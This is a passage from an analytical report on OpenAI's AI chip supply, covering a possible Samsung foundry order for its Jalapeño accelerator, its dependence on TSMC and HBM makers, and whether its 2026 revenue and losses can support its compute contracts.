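If Samsung and OpenAI confirmed an order, it would imply some minimum volume, since OpenAI would not pay the fixed costs for a handful of chips. If OpenAI were willing to add up to $500 to the cost of each accelerator, it would need at least 500,000 from Samsung to cover the $250 million assumed earlier for porting an existing chip, or at least 100,000 to cover the $50 million assumed for learning Samsung's process with a new generation. Those accelerators would draw about 625 and 125 megawatts, respectively.

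The $500 allowance is modest. Tan expected to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years for about 30 gigawatts, or nearly $12 billion per gigawatt. At 800,000 Jalapeños per gigawatt, that is about $15,000 per accelerator, including its share of the networking chips but not the memory. This is only a rough guide because Tan's figure covers several customers with different chips, but an extra $500 would be about 3 percent of the $15,000.

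Both minimum runs are smaller than the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI already has under contract for 2027. So even if both foundries make the same chip, which is the case most favorable to Tom's Hardware's claim, a confirmed Samsung order would not be evidence of more volume than Broadcom had already announced. The order could be a sign of greater ambitions, but outsiders would need to know its size to tell, for example from a contract value or a monthly wafer reservation.

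OpenAI's planned volume is still large. A million accelerators in 2027 would be a lot for a company's first chip. For comparison, Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 processors in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. OpenAI may well miss the date, since most of the output is due late in the year and chips that ship in December won't be running until 2028. The 5 gigawatts is less certain, and the 10 gigawatts by 2029 is even less so. But even if OpenAI reached only half of its goal, it would need about 4 million Jalapeños or the equivalent in later chips, whether or not Samsung made any of them.

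## What a second foundry would change in OpenAI's compute strategy

OpenAI set out its compute strategy on August 25, 2026, the day it published Jalapeño's first results. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes data centers, chips, models, a developer platform, products and AI devices as one system in which each layer improves the others. Better software gets more work out of the same chips. Chips designed for OpenAI's models make those models cheaper to run. Better models attract customers, whose usage shows OpenAI what to improve next.

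Friar sums up OpenAI's approach to suppliers as "Build for breadth, own for leverage." OpenAI buys from many companies because different chips are best for different jobs, and which ones are best keeps changing. It builds its own hardware only where designing the parts together gives it a large advantage. Friar also says that having credible alternatives among suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices down. TechInsights expects Jalapeño to give OpenAI leverage in negotiations with Nvidia.

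Friar names ten partners: Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank. They design chips, run data centers, or provide sites, energy and money. None of them is a foundry or a major memory maker, so OpenAI's public strategy of keeping several credible suppliers does not yet cover chip manufacturing, as it would if OpenAI added Samsung's foundry.

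OpenAI has also taken steps to make its data centers less dependent on one kind of chip. In November 2025, it agreed to design several generations of server racks with Foxconn, the world's largest maker of AI servers, without committing to buy anything. OpenAI said the work would broaden sourcing to more kinds of chips (OpenAI, 2025).

### Where OpenAI gets its computing power

Nvidia is still OpenAI's largest source of compute. In September 2025, the two companies announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, the first due in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed. By early 2026, that plan had become a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). But the planned capacity grew. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure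 of Intelligence* puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030.

About a third of that capacity, 4.25 gigawatts, is for PORTS-Pike, a campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. SB Energy, a data center developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, will build the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). The full plan is for 8 gigawatts. If Nvidia decides to back the other 3.75, OpenAI's total would rise to about 16 gigawatts, worth roughly $600 billion to Nvidia. Nvidia calls the $600 billion an "opportunity," and it includes capacity that Nvidia has only an option to support, though Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, treats it as money OpenAI has committed to spend.

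AMD and OpenAI announced a plan for 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators in October 2025. In November 2026, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X accelerators for six years (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). TensorWave expects to deliver the first of this capacity in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028 (每经网, *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施*, 2026). This capacity may count toward the 6 gigawatts.

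Google could become OpenAI's next chip supplier. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, cites an unnamed person as saying that OpenAI intended to buy Google's TPU accelerators. The terms were not final, and both companies declined to comment. Parekh therefore goes too far in writing that OpenAI "said" it would buy them, but also points to evidence that the plan is serious, since OpenAI advertised for an engineer to lead running its best models on TPUs, for training as well as inference.

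OpenAI rents much of its capacity from cloud companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, made up of about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $180 billion with others. These figures are a rough guide, because AIStockWire is a stock newsletter and counts each contract at face value even where the amount is a maximum.

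It is also hard to say how binding these contracts are. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, but lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's as non-cancelable. Anthropic had to disclose its terms in a filing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI has made no such filing. Oracle, at least, is still building. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle said in November 2026 it had secured all the money for its current round of investment.

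| Supplier | Size | Dates | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 GW | Through 2030 | "Existing and planned commitments" |
| Broadcom (Jalapeño and successors) | 10 GW | Late 2026 through 2029 | 1.3 GW under contract for 2027 |
| AMD | 6 GW | Start planned for 2026 | Announced plan, plus 457 MW signed with TensorWave |
| Cerebras | $10 billion | Agreed in 2026 | Order, by press reports |
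| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Intention, from one unnamed source |
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Agreed in 2025 | Signed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Agreed in 2025 | Signed |

The cloud contracts overlap with the gigawatts planned with chip makers, because cloud companies fill their data centers with many of the same chips. The plans with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD alone total 28 gigawatts, though the three companies may not all measure a gigawatt the same way.

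### Designers, foundries and memory makers

OpenAI can depend too heavily on a single designer, foundry or memory supplier for its accelerators. It has done the most to diversify its designers. If every plan went ahead, Nvidia would supply about 43 percent of the 28 gigawatts. A delay to an Nvidia product would still hurt, but OpenAI could shift some work to other chips.

Such a shift takes time. TechInsights points out that OpenAI has to keep old models running for years because business customers build their software around them. It expects OpenAI to put new or heavily used models on Jalapeño where that is clearly cheaper, and to leave existing ones on their current hardware.

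Adding chip designers does little to reduce OpenAI's dependence on TSMC, because all of them, including Google, use TSMC to make their main AI chips. Under present plans, all 28 gigawatts would use processors made by TSMC.

Ordering chips from Samsung would reduce that share, but probably not by much before 2030. By the earlier estimate, a tenth of the planned output of Samsung's Texas plant would give OpenAI at most about 1.2 gigawatts of Jalapeño-sized chips a year. If Samsung delivered that much in both 2028 and 2029, TSMC would still make more than 90 percent of the total.

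A small second source could still be valuable in an emergency. If TSMC stopped production, OpenAI could keep running its installed accelerators but could hardly add any more. With Samsung as a second source, OpenAI could keep adding some, and it would have a design ready if Samsung had spare capacity to make more. OpenAI might also get a little of this protection without placing its own order with Samsung. Google is reportedly considering Samsung for parts of a future TPU. If it goes ahead, customers for that TPU, which could include OpenAI, would receive silicon from both foundries.

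Ordering processors from Samsung could increase OpenAI's dependence on the company for memory. Press reports name only Samsung as a supplier of Jalapeño's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although OpenAI also signed a letter of intent with SK Hynix. Nvidia and AMD buy their HBM from the same few makers, so OpenAI also depends on those makers when it uses Nvidia or AMD chips. Cerebras is an exception because its very large chips have built-in memory.

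The table shows what would happen to OpenAI's own accelerators if either TSMC or Samsung stopped production. It assumes that each company packages the dies it makes, and that any SK Hynix memory works in the TSMC version.

| Who makes the dies | Who supplies the HBM | If TSMC stopped | If Samsung stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Samsung | No new chips | No new chips |
| TSMC | Samsung and SK Hynix | No new chips | TSMC's chips continue |
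| TSMC and Samsung | Samsung | Samsung's chips continue | No new chips |
| TSMC and Samsung | Samsung and SK Hynix | Samsung's chips continue | TSMC's chips continue |

If the reports about its memory are right, Jalapeño is in the top row, where either company can stop production. If OpenAI added Samsung's foundry and kept buying all its memory from Samsung, only Samsung could stop production. That would be an improvement, but it would strengthen Samsung's position in every negotiation. A disagreement over the price of memory could then affect the supply of processors, or the other way around.

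OpenAI would need two memory makers as well as two foundries to be protected against trouble at either Samsung or TSMC. Adding SK Hynix's memory to Jalapeño should cost far less than moving a processor to a new foundry, and OpenAI could do it whether or not it ever used Samsung's foundry. But SK Hynix announced in 2024 that TSMC would make the base dies of its HBM4, so a long stoppage at TSMC would eventually reduce SK Hynix's memory output too. An accelerator made almost entirely by Samsung would therefore be the least exposed to trouble at TSMC.

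### Training, time and power

Because Jalapeño does not train models, a version made by Samsung would leave OpenAI about as dependent on Nvidia for training as it is now. Ho told Axios that Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD were each "part of" the large amount of computing OpenAI needs. Google's TPUs could reduce its reliance on Nvidia for training, but TSMC makes those.

More inference chips would indirectly help with training. OpenAI uses Nvidia's accelerators for both inference and training, and Mathur (2026), in *'We made a chip and it is fast'*, reports that OpenAI plans to continue. Each request that OpenAI moves to its own chips frees some Nvidia capacity for training. A Samsung-made chip would do this as well as a TSMC-made one, as long as OpenAI had somewhere to install it.

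A Samsung-made chip would probably not arrive before 2028, too late to fix a shortage in 2027. That is after TensorWave expects to finish its AMD installations and after the 1.3 gigawatts that Broadcom has under contract.

By 2028, a lack of powered buildings may limit OpenAI more than a lack of chips. At the Ohio campus, for example, the first 800 megawatts should come online by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), but that is only a tenth of the planned 8 gigawatts of computing. SoftBank and SB Energy have to build at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation to supply the full campus. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that 9.2 gigawatts of that generation would come from natural gas.

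Nvidia calls "land, power and shell" a critical constraint on AI data centers, where a shell is the finished building without the computers. Nvidia wrote this while justifying an expensive guarantee, but SemiAnalysis and Broadcom have pointed to the same limit.

Nvidia agreed to support the Ohio site on condition that it hosts only Nvidia's computing equipment. OpenAI therefore cannot install Jalapeño or a Samsung-made successor in the capacity Nvidia backs, no matter how many of these chips it has or how efficient they are. It will need other sites for its own chips, such as Microsoft's, and may have to finance those sites without a chip maker's guarantee.

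Where power is the limit, extra chips are useful mainly if they do more work per watt than the ones they replace. A newer chip from Samsung could do that, since it would probably use a 2nm node and Jalapeño is already more efficient than Nvidia's Blackwell. But its efficiency would also have to compare well with that of a 2nm chip from TSMC, and chips from Samsung's foundry have repeatedly drawn complaints about high power use.

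### Revenue and losses in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). But its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Both figures come from information for investors that The Wall Street Journal obtained.

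The loss is an adjusted figure that excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which also warns that an operating loss differs from the cash a company uses up. OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter.

That is real progress, but costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Adding the loss to the revenue gives adjusted costs of about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. These totals combine inference with training, research and everything else, so they don't show whether OpenAI loses money serving its customers.

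Growth has slowed since. Annualized revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was running nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. If sales continue at the same pace in December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, a rise of 25 percent.

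Landymore also emphasizes that the $50 billion is $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier. Axios later reported that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If so, the difference is mostly due to accounting and does not mean that OpenAI lost customers.

### Whether OpenAI can afford its plans

Friar defends the spending by arguing that cheaper computing increases demand, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. If OpenAI halves the price of an answer, customers may find enough new uses to buy more than twice as many, which would raise revenue, but revenue would fall if they bought less than twice as many.

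The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times, and third-quarter revenue jumped, as Friar would predict. But OpenAI also released new models in that period, so the increase can't be attributed to the price cuts alone. Revenue was then flat in October and November. Two months is too short a period to refute the argument, but it is a reason not to assume that growth will continue.

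Using its own chips could greatly lower OpenAI's costs. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Tan's forecasts for Broadcom come to about $12 billion per gigawatt without memory, and HBM at $15 per gigabyte would add about $2.6 billion. This comparison overstates Broadcom's price advantage, because Nvidia's price includes conventional processors and other parts of a complete system, and Tan's average covers several customers. But the gap is more than $20 billion per gigawatt, so OpenAI could still save a lot.

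The gap also means that a Samsung-made accelerator could cost OpenAI considerably more than one from TSMC and still be cheaper than buying from Nvidia. In the earlier yield example, a large die cost about $2,000 at an 80 percent phone-chip yield and $7,600 at 55 percent. With 800,000 chips per gigawatt, the lower yield would add about $4.5 billion per gigawatt, less than a quarter of the gap.

OpenAI can also still raise money. The Straits Times reports that it is seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a stock market listing until 2027. At that valuation, selling 1 percent of the company would bring in $12.5 billion, more than the adjusted loss for the third quarter. But investors can change their minds quickly, and a slowdown in revenue would make money harder to raise just when OpenAI needed it most.

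The pessimistic view starts with the size of the contracts, which AIStockWire puts at $730.4 billion, more than fourteen times OpenAI's annualized revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, which is probably a generous assumption, that comes to $73 billion a year, or almost one and a half times that revenue. OpenAI would have to grow a lot just to pay for computing, before salaries or anything else. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability."

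Nvidia, OpenAI's main chip supplier, also has doubts about OpenAI's credit. It is guaranteeing up to $105 billion of the Ohio project because, it explained, AI labs may lack the financing capacity to secure large sites on their own. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion. The smaller guarantee limits Nvidia's risk and leaves more of the later phases for others to finance.

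Hong also raises the concern that demand for chips is partly artificial. Nvidia owns a stake in OpenAI and guarantees part of its rent, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's sales may depend on Nvidia's own money. Nvidia says this isn't circular financing because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is a fair answer about the lease, but it doesn't explain where OpenAI will get the money. A commentator quoted in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* said the test was whether the investments would eventually earn decent returns.

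If OpenAI has committed to too much computing capacity, its own chips will be harder to shed than rented ones. Nvidia says another tenant could take over the Ohio site because many companies already use Nvidia's chips and software. OpenAI has no plans to sell its Jalapeño chip, and nobody else has software for it. A long-term wafer reservation at Samsung would add to the costs OpenAI could not easily escape.

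The reservation would be a small part of the total cost. At the assumed $30,000 a wafer, 5,000 wafers a month from Texas would cost $1.8 billion a year, or less than 4 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue. But the finished accelerators would also need memory, packaging and data centers. Based on Huang's estimate, a data center costs roughly $20 billion per gigawatt before any Nvidia equipment, so OpenAI could probably afford Samsung's wafers long before it could afford everything else needed to use them all.
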